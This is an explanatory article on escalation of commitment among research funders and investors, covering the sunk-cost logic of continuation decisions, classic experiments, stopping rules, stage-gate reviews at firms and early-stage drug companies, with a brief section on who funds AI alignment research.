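# Escalation of commitment by research funders and investors

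## What is escalation of commitment, and how does it differ from justified persistence?

Escalation of commitment is the tendency of people and organisations to keep funding a course of action when, on the evidence then available, stopping has the higher expected value. It is colloquially known as throwing good money after bad. Writers also speak of the sunk cost fallacy, or of the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments kept financing although, according to the online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, they knew it would never succeed commercially. A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. Escalation is slightly broader, because a person can also escalate after a verbal promise, before spending anything, as Camerer and Weber (1998) point out in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of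 Commitment*. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled results from more than 35 years of organisational research on the topic.

An observer who sees only that someone has paid to continue a disappointing project cannot tell whether this is escalation or sensible persistence. Brockner (1992) describes two forces that may lie behind such a payment. One is a forward-looking judgement about what further commitment will bring, in which earlier spending matters only to the extent that it helps show whether continuing makes sense. The other is a wish to show that the original choice was correct.

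### The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

Here, a backer is whoever supplies the money, whether a company paying for its own laboratory, a venture capital firm, a science agency, a charitable foundation or a government ministry. A project is the work the money pays for. The backer faces a continuation decision whenever it can either release more money or stop, and termination is the decision to give the project no more money.

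A backer can err by funding a project it should have stopped (wrongful continuation) or by stopping one it should have funded (wrongful termination). People mean the first error when they talk about escalation. Heath (1995) argued that researchers had neglected wrongful termination, and that sunk costs can cause it because people set budgets for their investments and track spending against them. In his experiments, as Fennema (2008) summarises them, undergraduates sometimes halted an investment even though its future benefits exceeded its future costs. Heath therefore warned that advice on curbing escalation helps only people who ought to curb it.

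Wrongful continuation is also easier to notice than wrongful termination. It leaves a record of spending and a failed project, whereas nobody usually finds out what a wrongly terminated project would have produced. A backer that cut off every struggling project would never escalate and might look disciplined, even while it repeatedly abandoned good work.

### The continuation rule

Whether to continue depends on five quantities, all of them about the future:

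- *p*, the probability that the project succeeds if the backer continues;
- *V*, the value of the payoff if it does;
- *C*, the remaining cost of finishing;
- *A*, the net value of the best other use of the remaining money (what that money would achieve elsewhere, minus the money itself);
- *S*, whatever the backer recovers by stopping, such as the resale price of equipment.

The backer should continue only if

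*p* × *V* − *C* > *A* + *S*.

*S* can be negative, because stopping sometimes costs money. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, list the benefits and costs that arise only if a project stops alongside those that arise if it is completed. A utility that shuts down a nuclear reactor, for example, has to dismantle or entomb it. Exit costs also make Concorde a less clear example of escalation than its fame suggests. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an account in which political and legal obstacles prevented either government from pulling out. If withdrawal would have brought heavy legal penalties, those penalties belonged in the calculation, and we would need to know their size before calling the later payments a mistake.

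Past spending does not appear in the rule because it cancels out. If a backer has already spent *K*, it ends up with *p* × *V* − *C* − *K* by continuing and *A* + *S* − *K* by stopping. *K* is subtracted from both amounts, so it cannot change which is larger.

Suppose a project has cost 4 million so far, needs 2 million more, and has a 10% chance of a payoff worth 15 million. Suppose also that the backer would recover nothing by stopping and that its best alternative breaks even, so *A* and *S* are both zero. The expected return is 1.5 million, which is less than the remaining cost of 2 million, so the backer should stop. If the chance of success were 20% instead, the expected return would be 3 million, which is 1 million more than the remaining cost, and the backer should continue.

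| Millions | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Remaining cost | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected value of continuing | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Continuing, with the 4 million included | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| Stopping, with the 4 million included | −4.0 | −4.0 |

At a 20% chance of success, the project may be years late and far over budget. The backer expects to lose 3 million on it overall and, with hindsight, should never have started. Continuing is still right, because stopping would lose 4 million. The break-even chance in this example is 2 divided by 15, or about 13%, and it would be the same if the backer had already spent 40 million or nothing.

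The answer does depend on what else the money could do. If the backer knows of another project that would turn the same 2 million into 3.5 million of value, *A* is 1.5 million, and the backer should stop even at a 20% chance of success. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) likewise define the correct choice for a manager with a disappointing new product by comparing the expected outcome of staying with the product against the expected value of using the funds elsewhere. A project can be worth more than its remaining cost and still be the wrong one to fund, which matters for backers with fixed budgets because they usually have more applicants than they can fund.

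### Where past spending comes back in

A project's history can still matter to a backer's decision. The money already spent is itself irrelevant, but spending it changes factors that the rule takes into account.

Most obviously, past spending reduces the cost that remains. Camerer and Weber illustrate this with the film *Titanic*, using partly assumed figures. A studio budgets 150 million dollars for a film and expects it to earn 200 million. Partway through, the studio has spent 200 million and learns that finishing will take another 85 million. Because half a film is worth nothing, the studio should pay the 85 million to obtain 200 million, even though it will have spent 285 million in total and will lose money on the film. Camerer and Weber blame the optimistic initial cost forecast, not the decision to finish.

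Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, turned this observation into a model of a project's whole life. They used the time-adjusted rate of return, a measure from accounting, to work out what a project's *future* costs could be expected to earn at each stage. As a simplified example that ignores the timing of payments, suppose a project is expected to cost 6 million and bring in 9 million, a return of 50%, and the backer then learns of a 2 million overrun. If the news arrives before work begins, the backer faces 8 million of costs for 9 million of income, a return of 12.5%. If it arrives after the backer has spent 4 million, the remaining costs are 4 million for the same income, a return of 125%. A backer that can earn 30% elsewhere should therefore drop the project in the first case and finish it in the second. In Northcraft and Wolf's account, whether a financial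 setback is a reason to stop depends on both its size and the stage the project has reached. They add that a manager may treat bad news as a cue to redirect the work within a project, rather than carry on unchanged or give up.

Past spending can also be evidence about *p* and *C*. McAfee and colleagues, in a 2007 analysis that *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes at length, point out that when a given sum fails to finish a job, the backer learns something about how much the job needs. That information may favour continuing or stopping. Heavy spending on a bridge usually means that it is nearly complete, but in a search for something that may not exist, it may mean that the searchers have already tried the promising places. The size of the past investment carries no information only in the special case where the chance of success from the next unit of spending stays constant regardless of how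 much has been spent. McAfee and colleagues also note that a firm with limited funds has less left for a fresh start once it has sunk a large share of them in one project, which lowers the value of the alternatives.

So a manager who defends a project by mentioning past spending has not necessarily committed a fallacy. It helps to ask which of the five quantities the spending has changed, and by how much. A manager who says "We have spent 4 million, so the test rig exists and the remaining work is cheap" has given a reason to continue, unlike one who says "We have spent 4 million and cannot let it go to waste."

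### What it takes to show that someone escalated

The outcome alone does not prove whether a backer's decision to continue was escalation or justified persistence. In the example above, a backer who correctly continues at a 20% chance of success will lose the further 2 million four times out of five, while one in ten of those who wrongly continue at 10% will collect 15 million. Staw (1981), whose earlier experiments had launched much of this research, asked whether the familiar stories of escalation reveal a pattern of errors or whether observers merely pick out the decisions that happened to turn out badly. Hindsight adds to the problem, because people who know that a project failed tend to overestimate how easily someone could have avoided the failure.

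Anyone who claims that a backer escalated therefore has to establish what the backer knew at the time, what it still had to pay and could still expect to gain, and what else it could have done with the money. This standard comes mainly from Heath and from Northcraft and Wolf, who said researchers must look at the return on future costs before calling persistence irrational. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that Heath, in his review of the literature, criticized most escalation studies for failing to control for what people believed at the outset.

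Whether a backer should continue after bad news depends partly on their initial beliefs. Suppose two backers are considering the same project, with the 13% break-even point from before. One began with good reason to think its chance of success was 60%, while the other thought it was 20%. Both receive a bad progress report, of a kind twice as likely for a project that will fail as for one that will succeed. By the ordinary rules of probability, the optimist should now put the chance of success at 43% and the sceptic should put it at 11%. The optimist should continue and the sceptic should stop, and neither has made a mistake. A researcher who saw only that the person who chose the project kept funding it, while a newcomer did not, might mistake this for escalation.

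Camerer and Weber made this objection to much of the evidence outside the laboratory. In 1998 they counted only four field studies with multiple observations that claimed to find harmful escalation. One linked banks' write-offs of bad loans to turnover among their managers. They argued that rational people who held different opinions and revised them slowly could explain three of the four equally well. Laboratory work has a related weakness. Tan (1995) observed that most sunk-cost experiments leave out explicit estimates of future returns, and found that the effect weakens when subjects have them. Without them subjects must guess, and those told that a firm has invested heavily may reasonably assume it had good reason to be confident.

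The fourth field study concerned professional basketball, and Camerer and Weber's re-examination of it shows what meeting the standard involves. In the annual draft of the National Basketball Association (NBA), teams take turns choosing new players, and an early pick is a costly commitment. In 1995, Staw and Hoang found that players chosen early got more time on court than their performance justified. Several explanations other than escalation were possible. Weak teams tend to choose first, so they may have had only poor substitutes for their early picks. Draft position may have reflected real ability that the match statistics missed. Famous players may have sold tickets. First-round players may also have had guaranteed contracts, so benching them would have saved no money.

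Camerer and Weber collected data on 229 players from the drafts of 1986 to 1991, expecting the effect to vanish once they accounted for such explanations. They first reproduced the original result: each place further down the draft was associated with 22 fewer minutes on court in a player's second season and 11 fewer in his fifth. They then added the quality of each player's substitutes and an outside expert's pre-draft ranking of the players. Fan appeal was harder to measure because trading-card prices barely varied after 1990 and the league did not release the vote counts for its All-Star game. Finally, they predicted each player's performance from his earlier record and draft position, and tested whether draft position still affected playing time after controlling for that prediction. The effect remained at about half its original strength, falling from 14 minutes per place in the second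 season to 2 in the fifth, and was statistically significant only in the second and third seasons.

This is decent evidence that escalation exists where money and professional reputations are at stake. Estimates of its size need caution, however, because the simpler method had roughly doubled the effect and made it seem to last longer. The cause also remained uncertain, since Camerer and Weber conceded that teams which began too hopeful or learned too slowly would produce the same figures. Few decisions about research funding come with performance data as detailed and frequently updated as a basketball player's statistics.

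### Alignment research and who pays for it

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes work on training methods, ways to inspect what happens inside a model, and tests for deceptive behaviour. Much of it belongs to research agendas, which are groups of related projects based on a shared idea of what will work. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI fund their own teams. Funding outside the companies comes largely from philanthropies such as Coefficient Giving (known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy) and from public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

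The continuation rule applies to these backers as it does to a film studio, but they have much less information to apply it with. A studio will eventually see ticket sales. A successful alignment agenda would mostly prevent harm from future AI systems, and that benefit has no market price, so the funder has to use judgement to estimate both the chance of success and its value.

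## Why do people keep backing a losing choice, and what gets them to stop?

Most of the evidence on why people escalate comes from experiments in which volunteers read about an investment that has gone badly and say whether they would put more money into it. This lets researchers control what the decision-maker knew, which is rarely clear from funding records. But many of the volunteers have been students, and nearly all of the money has been imaginary.

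### The founding experiments

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students make a simulated investment decision. He varied whether a student was personally responsible for an earlier investment and whether that investment had turned out well or badly. Students who felt responsible for a failed investment put more money into it than students whose investment had succeeded, even though one would expect people to cut back after a bad result. The usual explanation is self-justification. Stopping would mean admitting that the original choice was a mistake, while spending more lets people keep hoping to prove it right.

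Attempts to repeat this experiment have had uneven results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one with mixed results, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), and one that failed, by Białek and colleagues (2021). *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings from a replication whose methods the researchers had registered in advance. The effect of personal responsibility is well known, but these results make it less certain.

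The other founding work is *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). In its best-known scenario, participants imagined running an airline company that had put 10 million dollars into developing a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that was faster and far more economical. Participants were asked whether to spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish their own. Other participants read that work had not started, and that an employee was proposing to spend the last 1 million dollars of research funds on a plane that would be just as inferior to the rival's. Arkes and Blumer later repeated both versions with the company described from outside, so that participants no longer imagined running it.

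| Version of the radar scenario | Would spend the money |
|---|---|
| You are president, project 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| You are president, project not started | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Someone else's company, project 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Someone else's company, project not started | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Imagining themselves as the company's president made people more willing to continue, as Staw's work would predict. But almost two thirds of the people with no connection to the company also wanted it to finish the plane, so personal responsibility cannot be the whole explanation.

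It is harder to say how much of the gap between the started and unstarted projects comes from sunk cost, because the two differ in more than past spending. A 10-million-dollar plane might be better than a 1-million-dollar one. To address this, Arkes and Blumer raised the price of the unstarted plane to 10 million, and again 10 of 60 people said yes. But then one group had to pay 1 million for a finished plane and the other had to pay 10 million, which is a good reason to answer differently under the continuation rule.

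Another of Arkes and Blumer's experiments has a more serious problem. Participants imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then found that both trips fell on the same weekend. Of 61 people, 33 (54%) chose Michigan, which Arkes and Blumer attributed to its larger sunk cost. They then asked other students to imagine winning a free trip to either place and learning that the Michigan trip was worth $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50. Of these 86 students, 44 (51%) chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer took the similarity as equivocal evidence about personal involvement, but it also casts doubt on their explanation of the first result, because the second group had spent nothing and still chose the more expensive trip about as often. Perhaps many students took the higher price as a sign of a better weekend.

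In one experiment that used real money, Arkes and Blumer randomly charged people buying season tickets to a university theatre either the full 15 dollars or a price reduced by 2 or 7 dollars. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. People often cite this experiment because the buyers did not know they were being studied, but it had only 54 usable participants, and the early difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction.

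Economics teaching did not seem to help. When Arkes and Blumer gave the original ski question to 61 economics students who had covered sunk costs that semester, 33% chose the Michigan trip, compared with 36% of psychology students who had never taken economics. The doubt about what the ski question measures applies here too.

Using students as subjects may matter less than one would expect. *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) reports that a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found similar escalation among undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals. Using imaginary money is a bigger limitation, because a volunteer who stops a pretend project loses no salary, reputation or colleagues.

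The wording of these scenarios also affects the answers. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, rewrote the radar scenario so that, for some participants, the project would close unless they acted to authorise more money, while for others it would continue unless they acted to stop it. In the first of four experiments, with 82 students in Hong Kong, willingness to continue averaged 57 out of 100 when continuing required an action and 40 when stopping did. The gap was smaller in the later experiments, and the pooled effect was a modest 0.37 standard deviations. Feldman and Wong argue that bad news makes people want to do something, so they lean towards whichever option counts as acting. The earlier studies by Staw and by Arkes and Blumer presented continuing as a new allocation of money, which may have increased the escalation they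 found. For a backer, the finding casts some doubt on the intuitive idea that people will be more careful if they have to sign for each new payment.

### Self-justification, losses and the wish to finish

If people keep backing a losing choice to justify themselves, the person who made the original choice should continue more readily than a newcomer with the same information. Two other explanations do not depend on who made the choice.

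One explanation is that people see stopping as accepting a loss. This draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a project has cost 4 million, needs 2 million more, and has a one-in-four chance of a 6 million payoff. The expected payoff is 1.5 million, less than the 2 million still needed, so the backer should stop. Now suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in millions, so losing 4 million hurts by 2.0 units and losing 6 million by about 2.45. A backer who measures losses from the start of the project faces a certain pain of 2.0 on stopping. Continuing brings a three-in-four chance of 2.45 and a one-in-four chance of breaking even, an average of about 1.84, so it feels better than stopping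 even though it loses money on average.

If the same backer treats the 4 million as gone and counts from today, continuing no longer looks attractive. Stopping now costs nothing, while continuing carries a three-in-four chance of losing 2 million and a one-in-four chance of gaining 4 million. Even if gains please as much as equal losses hurt, the expected pain (about 1.06) exceeds the expected pleasure (0.5). According to prospect theory, people also give extra weight to certain outcomes, which makes the sure loss from stopping look even worse to a backer who still counts the 4 million.

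Arkes and Blumer thought the underlying motive was a wish not to appear wasteful. In one of their scenarios, this wish led people to *refuse* a good investment. Participants imagined owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's superior press for 10,000 dollars. When they had just spent 200,000 dollars on delivery trucks, 77% bought the press. When they had just spent it on a new press of their own, only 53% did, although the competitor's press offered the same proportional improvement over their existing one in both cases. Several who refused explained that they already had a good, expensive press. Past spending can therefore discourage people from funding something better, and a remedy aimed only at getting them to stop backing a losing choice would not address that.

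The remaining explanation is nearness to completion. People try harder as a goal gets closer, a pattern that psychologists first described in rats running towards food. Liang cites studies in which the desire to continue a project grew as it neared its end, and notes that Conlon and Garland found this in 1993 whether or not the decision-maker was responsible for the project. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that Keil, Mann and Rai found a similar pattern in software projects, where the best explanation of escalation was that people tended to replace the goal of making money with the goal of finishing. Some of this extra effort is sensible, because the remaining cost falls as a project advances, but it becomes escalation when the wish to finish outweighs the value of finishing.

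Sleesman and colleagues compared these explanations across more than 160 studies. People tended to escalate more when they had already spent money and time, and Liang reports that the meta-analysis identified self-justification as a powerful driver. In *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, Wang pooled 20 experiments on sunk costs alone and found a large effect, which was stronger for IT projects than for others. Wang notes that because software is intangible, it is hard to judge how much of the work is done, so people may believe they are 90% finished when they are not. Progress on research projects is often hard to judge too.

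Most of these studies share a weakness that pooling them does not remove. People who chose a project, spent heavily on it and brought it close to completion usually also believed in it from the start. Unless researchers measure that belief, they may mistake the effect of optimism for an effect of responsibility or sunk cost.

### An experiment that measured beliefs

Biyalogorsky and colleagues designed an experiment to separate responsibility from early optimism. About two thirds of the 142 participants were full-time MBA students, and the rest were mid-level managers on an executive MBA programme. All read a case about a company deciding whether to invest 2.5 million dollars in machinery and launch an improved valve for truck emissions. In the case, an analyst forecast good profits and estimated how much each uncertainty mattered to success: 70% for market share, 22% for the main competitor's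 response and 8% for market growth.

Some participants decided whether to launch the valve. They read that success would put them on the fast track to senior management, and those who launched it became its brand manager. The others only gave their forecasts, anonymously, to a boss who would decide. In the scenario, they then spent two years on a different project before returning to help reassess the valve.

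By then the product had done badly. The market had grown faster than expected, but a production problem that nobody could correct had kept market share well below forecast. In a revised report, the expected value of carrying on was substantially below the guaranteed cash from selling the equipment. Earlier experiments had lacked such an explicit comparison of future returns. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin had shown 20 academic experts the financial figures from an earlier version of the case, and all 20 chose to stop.

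Biyalogorsky and colleagues excluded seven people who had declined to launch the product and five whose own forecasts implied that they would have declined. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) kept the product. The researchers then tested three possible explanations.

In the first route, which Biyalogorsky and colleagues call decision involvement inertia, people understand the bad news but continue because they made the original decision. Involvement predicted continuing when the researchers left participants' beliefs out of the analysis, but the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = .12) once they controlled for each participant's updated view of the product's prospects. The researchers concluded that involvement is not necessary for escalation.

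That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that involvement has no effect. Controlling for beliefs hardly changed the estimate. Involvement multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3 before the control and 2.2 after it, though such ratios are not strictly comparable between models with different controls. The 95% range around the second ratio runs from roughly 0.8 to 6, which is consistent with a large effect or none. The less involved group also probably felt some commitment. In a separate check with other students, people in that condition averaged 5.1 on a nine-point scale of commitment and responsibility, against 7.2 for those who made the launch decision.

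The second route, decision involvement distortion, also begins with the original decision, but here it biases how people interpret new information. If this were happening, people who had chosen to launch would revise their beliefs differently from people who had only given a forecast. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups on overall prospects, any of the three market factors or the importance given to those factors.

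On the third route, belief inertia distortion, early optimism alone is enough to bend the reading of later evidence. Separating this from sensible updating takes some care, because a person with good reason for optimism *should* give up hope more slowly. The researchers therefore looked for traces that sensible updating would not leave, and found them in three places:

- Someone's general optimism about the product at launch made the later market share and market growth look better, over and above what that person had originally expected of each. It made no difference to views of the competitor's response, about which participants had received no news.
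- Participants changed their minds about what mattered. Nothing they read suggested that market share had become less important, yet for each point by which their rating of a factor fell, they cut its importance by roughly 2 points out of 100. Those who accepted that market share was poor could thus decide that market share mattered less.
- People counted their optimism twice. They had already used it in judging the individual factors, and they added it again when they formed an overall view.

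The main weakness is that Biyalogorsky and colleagues measured the updated beliefs after participants had decided whether to continue, so some may have adjusted their stated beliefs to fit the choice. Arkes and Blumer had the same problem in 1985. People who imagined that the radar plane was 90% complete gave it a 41% chance of financial success, compared with 34% among those who imagined it had not been started, and Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate caused the decision or followed from it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues reply that if responsibility had caused such rationalising, the more involved group would have ended up with different beliefs, and it did not. This does not rule out the possibility that people justify a choice to themselves regardless of how involved they were.

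Other evidence also suggests that people keep backing a losing choice because of how they interpret news about it. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran three experiments, including a direct replication of a widely cited 1987 study, and found no sign that people who had received bad news sought information that supported their choice. If the problem is interpretation, giving committed backers more reports may do little good, because they will interpret them in light of their early hopes.

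### New decision-makers

If people continue to defend their own choices, handing the decision to someone else should help. Liang tested this with MBA students and a version of the same valve case. When the company had set no minimum performance in advance, 67% of those who had launched the product chose to continue, compared with 35% of those who took over a product someone else had launched. In a second study with much worse sales, the figures were 60% and 25%.

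These differences are large. Across the two studies combined, responsibility multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.5. That is close to the uncertain estimate from Biyalogorsky and colleagues, which makes it more likely that their experiment was too small to detect a real effect. But Liang did not control for initial beliefs, so some of the difference may exist because people who had already judged the product worth launching were more optimistic about it.

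Because of belief inertia, replacing the decision-maker may not be enough. In the 2006 experiment, participants who had only forecast success revised their beliefs in the same biased way as those who had made the launch decision. A new programme officer who starts by reading the original proposal, with its confident estimates, may form the same early view and then discount the same bad news. Biyalogorsky and colleagues therefore recommend giving the decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project, a much stricter condition than not having chosen it. A backer could approximate this by asking the newcomer to estimate the remaining cost and likely payoff from current data before reading the old forecast.

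Results from outside the classroom are consistent with a partial benefit from changing the decision-maker. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley found that such changes in commercial lending reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is a minimum standard, set in advance, below which the backer will end the project. It should counter belief inertia, because the backer decides what bad news will mean before it arrives. Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that such rules reduced escalation. But when Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested managers on a new-product case in 1997, rules that the managers set for themselves were of little value, partly because an accurate rule was hard to define for such a complicated decision, and some managers ignored the rule they had written. A rule from an informed outside source worked better.

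Liang found that a stopping rule can even make people more likely to continue. In the first study, some participants learned that the valve had to hold at least 25% of the market. Its share then fell from 25.25% to 23.75%, so under the rule they should have stopped. Yet 73% of them chose to continue, compared with 51% of those who saw the same results without a rule. In the second study, the minimum was 10% and the share fell to 9.5%. There, 60% of participants with the rule continued, compared with 43% of those without it.

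| Chose to continue | With a stopping rule | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 23.75%, launched the product | 77% | 67% |
| Share of 23.75%, took it over | 69% | 35% |
| Share of 9.5%, launched the product | 65% | 60% |
| Share of 9.5%, took it over | 56% | 25% |

The rule had most of its harmful effect on the newcomers. Without it, they were more willing to stop than the people who had launched the product, but with it they continued almost as often. Liang suggests that participants began to treat the minimum as a target, comparing 23.75% with 25%, which looked close enough to reach, instead of with the company's much higher original ambitions. Those who had the rule rated the same performance as less bad and the company's objective as more attainable.

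A more reasonable process may also be at work. A company that sets its minimum at 25% has told its managers that 25% would be acceptable, so they could fairly infer that 23.75% is not a disaster. The second study deserves less weight than the first. Its printed percentages and test statistics correspond to 94 people, although 121 should have remained after the exclusions Liang describes. The overall effect of the rule also fell just short of conventional significance.

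Both studies used projects that narrowly missed their minimum, so they don't show what happens when a project falls far below it. They suggest that someone must have the authority and the will to enforce a rule when the shortfall is small. A participant in Liang's experiments could read the rule, notice that the product had fallen short, and continue without penalty.

### Accountability for the process

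Simonson and Staw also found that participants who expected to account for how they reached a decision escalated less, while those who expected to answer for the outcome tended to escalate more. This fits self-justification, since people who are judged on results have a reason to keep a failing project alive until the results improve.

The finding has not held up well. Researchers later copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. A second experiment, with a larger sample and stronger accountability instructions, also found none. Asking backers to document their reasoning may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but this evidence no longer gives much ground for expecting it to curb escalation.

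Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest a related exercise in which decision-makers write down how they might be wrong, so that they have to consider the negative evidence. They are cautious about it, however, citing work by Bolton which suggests that careful analysis does little to change a belief that was not formed through such analysis.

### How one mistake affects the next decision

Nearly all of these experiments examine a single project, whereas a funder makes such decisions year after year and remembers how earlier ones turned out. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 302 managers who work on innovation. The experiments compared the effects of earlier commission errors, in which a manager had pursued a project that went on to fail, and omission errors, in which a manager had abandoned a project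 that later proved promising.

Managers who had made a commission error expected to feel more regret if they kept another failing project, which made them less likely to escalate. Those who had made an omission error expected more regret if they dropped the new project, which made them more likely to escalate. The first effect appeared only among managers who were less concerned with duties and avoiding losses, and the second only among those strongly oriented towards ideals and gains.

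Nickel and colleagues define these errors by how the projects turned out, so the errors do not correspond exactly to wrongful continuation and wrongful termination. A backer who rightly funds a project with a 20% chance of success will usually see it fail, and may feel the same regret as one who funded a hopeless project. That regret could make the backer quicker to stop next time, even though the original decision was right.

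Backers seldom learn what an abandoned project would have produced, so they are often reminded of money lost on failures and rarely of successes they gave up. On its own, the regret that Nickel and colleagues describe would then gradually make an experienced backer too quick to abandon projects. But a single conspicuous success by a rival could make the same backer unwilling to drop the next weak project.

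## Do firms end failing research and product projects too late?

In most of the experiments described so far, a volunteer made one decision about one project. Companies rarely decide only once. Many review each new product several times on a schedule, so that nobody has to make the awkward proposal to end a colleague's project.

### How a gate process should work

The best-known version is the stage-gate process, which Bergmann and Smolnik, in *Structuring and managing the new product development process*, trace to Cooper's work in the late 1980s. Each stage is a period of work with its own budget, and a gate is a review where managers decide whether to fund the next stage. Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, describes a common five-stage form in which a team quickly assesses an idea, investigates it in detail, develops the product, tests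 it, and then starts full production and launches it. Each stage usually costs more than the one before.

During a stage, people from engineering, manufacturing, marketing and finance collect evidence about the product and use it to forecast the product's costs and earnings in a business case. Managers at the gate then decide whether to continue or end the project. Each stage improves the estimates of *p*, *V* and *C*, and managers can apply the continuation rule again at each gate before the expensive work begins.

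This only helps if the early evidence can expose a bad project, and if somebody revises the business case when better evidence arrives.

### Sony Ericsson

Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, found that neither condition held reliably at Sony Ericsson, a former maker of mobile phones. They reviewed how the company allocated resources and saw projects escalate through a process meant to keep the initial commitment small.

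In the early stages, uncertainty made business cases hard to disprove. The sales forecast for a phone that does not yet exist is largely guesswork, and a sceptical manager can counter it only with another guess. *Rational versus intuitive gatekeeping* also places the likely start of escalation in this period, when fruitless projects look much like promising ones.

As projects progressed, people could more easily obtain information that would disprove the business case, but by then they were concentrating on finishing, which discouraged them from updating the forecast. The wish to finish can therefore cause harm before managers meet to decide whether a project should continue. A manager who cares only about profit will still approve a bad project if the forecast is a year out of date.

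Surprisingly, Klingebiel and Esser also found that when someone revised a business case downwards, the project attracted more attention within the company, which appeared to make the company less likely to stop it. Perhaps the attention brought in senior people who wanted to rescue the project. But companies may also take more care over forecasts for their most important products and have better reasons to continue them. In that case, the project would have survived because it was important, not because it attracted attention.

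Klingebiel and Esser replicated the three findings with data from a second company, so the findings are probably not peculiar to Sony Ericsson. Two companies are still a small sample for judging how common the problem is. The study is more useful for explaining how a gate can stop working, since a company could hold every review on schedule and still make its only real decision at the start.

### What happens when everyone sees the bad news

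Schmidt's dissertation experiment, supervised by Roger Calantone, avoided the problem of outdated forecasts by giving participants new figures at every gate. The 285 participants were business people on executive MBA programmes. They averaged seven years of work experience, but only 1.6 years in product development.

The product was a sensor for cars. Some participants chose which of two sensors the company would develop, while others did not. Schmidt also varied whether the product was highly innovative or an incremental improvement. Everyone then received the same forecasts, which fell further below management's objectives at each of three gates. The best decision was to stop before launch, and Schmidt offered 200 dollars to whoever decided best.

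At the first of these gates, before development, 82% of participants with the innovative product continued, compared with 72% of those with the incremental one. At the next, before testing, the figures were 43% and 30%. At the last, before launch, the type of product made no significant difference. Schmidt's totals imply that roughly four in ten participants approved the launch.

Bad news clearly reduced overall support, which fell from about 77% to 36% between the first two gates. Support then stopped falling, even though the forecasts had worsened. Everyone answered at every gate, including people who had already voted to stop, so support did not level off simply because doubters had dropped out.

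Personal responsibility mattered most at the beginning. At the first gate, 84% of people who had chosen the product continued, compared with 69% of those who had not, but the difference was no longer significant at the second gate. The early effect of innovation came entirely from people who had not chosen the product. Among them, 79% continued when the sensor was innovative and 60% when it was incremental. Among those who had chosen the product, 84% continued in both cases.

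Some of the extra patience with innovative products may have been reasonable. Forecasts for unfamiliar products are based on less experience, so a poor forecast is weaker evidence against the product. This also makes such projects hard to stop, because their supporters can always say that the forecast is unreliable. Klingebiel and Esser found a similar difficulty in Sony Ericsson's early business cases.

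### Drug companies with only one drug

Drug development allows a test with real money at stake, because companies must go through similar stages and much of what they do is public. Phase I trials mainly check whether a drug is safe, usually in fewer than 30 people. Phase II trials test safety and effectiveness in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III trials may involve thousands. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, cite average costs at large companies of $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases, in 2000 prices. A company that drops a weak drug after Phase I therefore avoids most of the expense.

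Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. They compared mature companies with early-stage ones, which had annual revenues of at most $30 million and typically had one or two drugs in development and none on the market. They also split the early-stage companies by whether they held at least $30 million in cash.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage, little cash | Early-stage, more cash |
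|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 63 of 139 (45%) | 28 of 55 (51%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 of 63 (35%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |

The early-stage companies also had worse medical results. Tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in their Phase II trials, compared with 12% in mature companies' trials. Among the drugs that had moved to Phase II within two years, US regulators eventually approved 8.5% of those from early-stage companies and 28.6% of those from mature ones.

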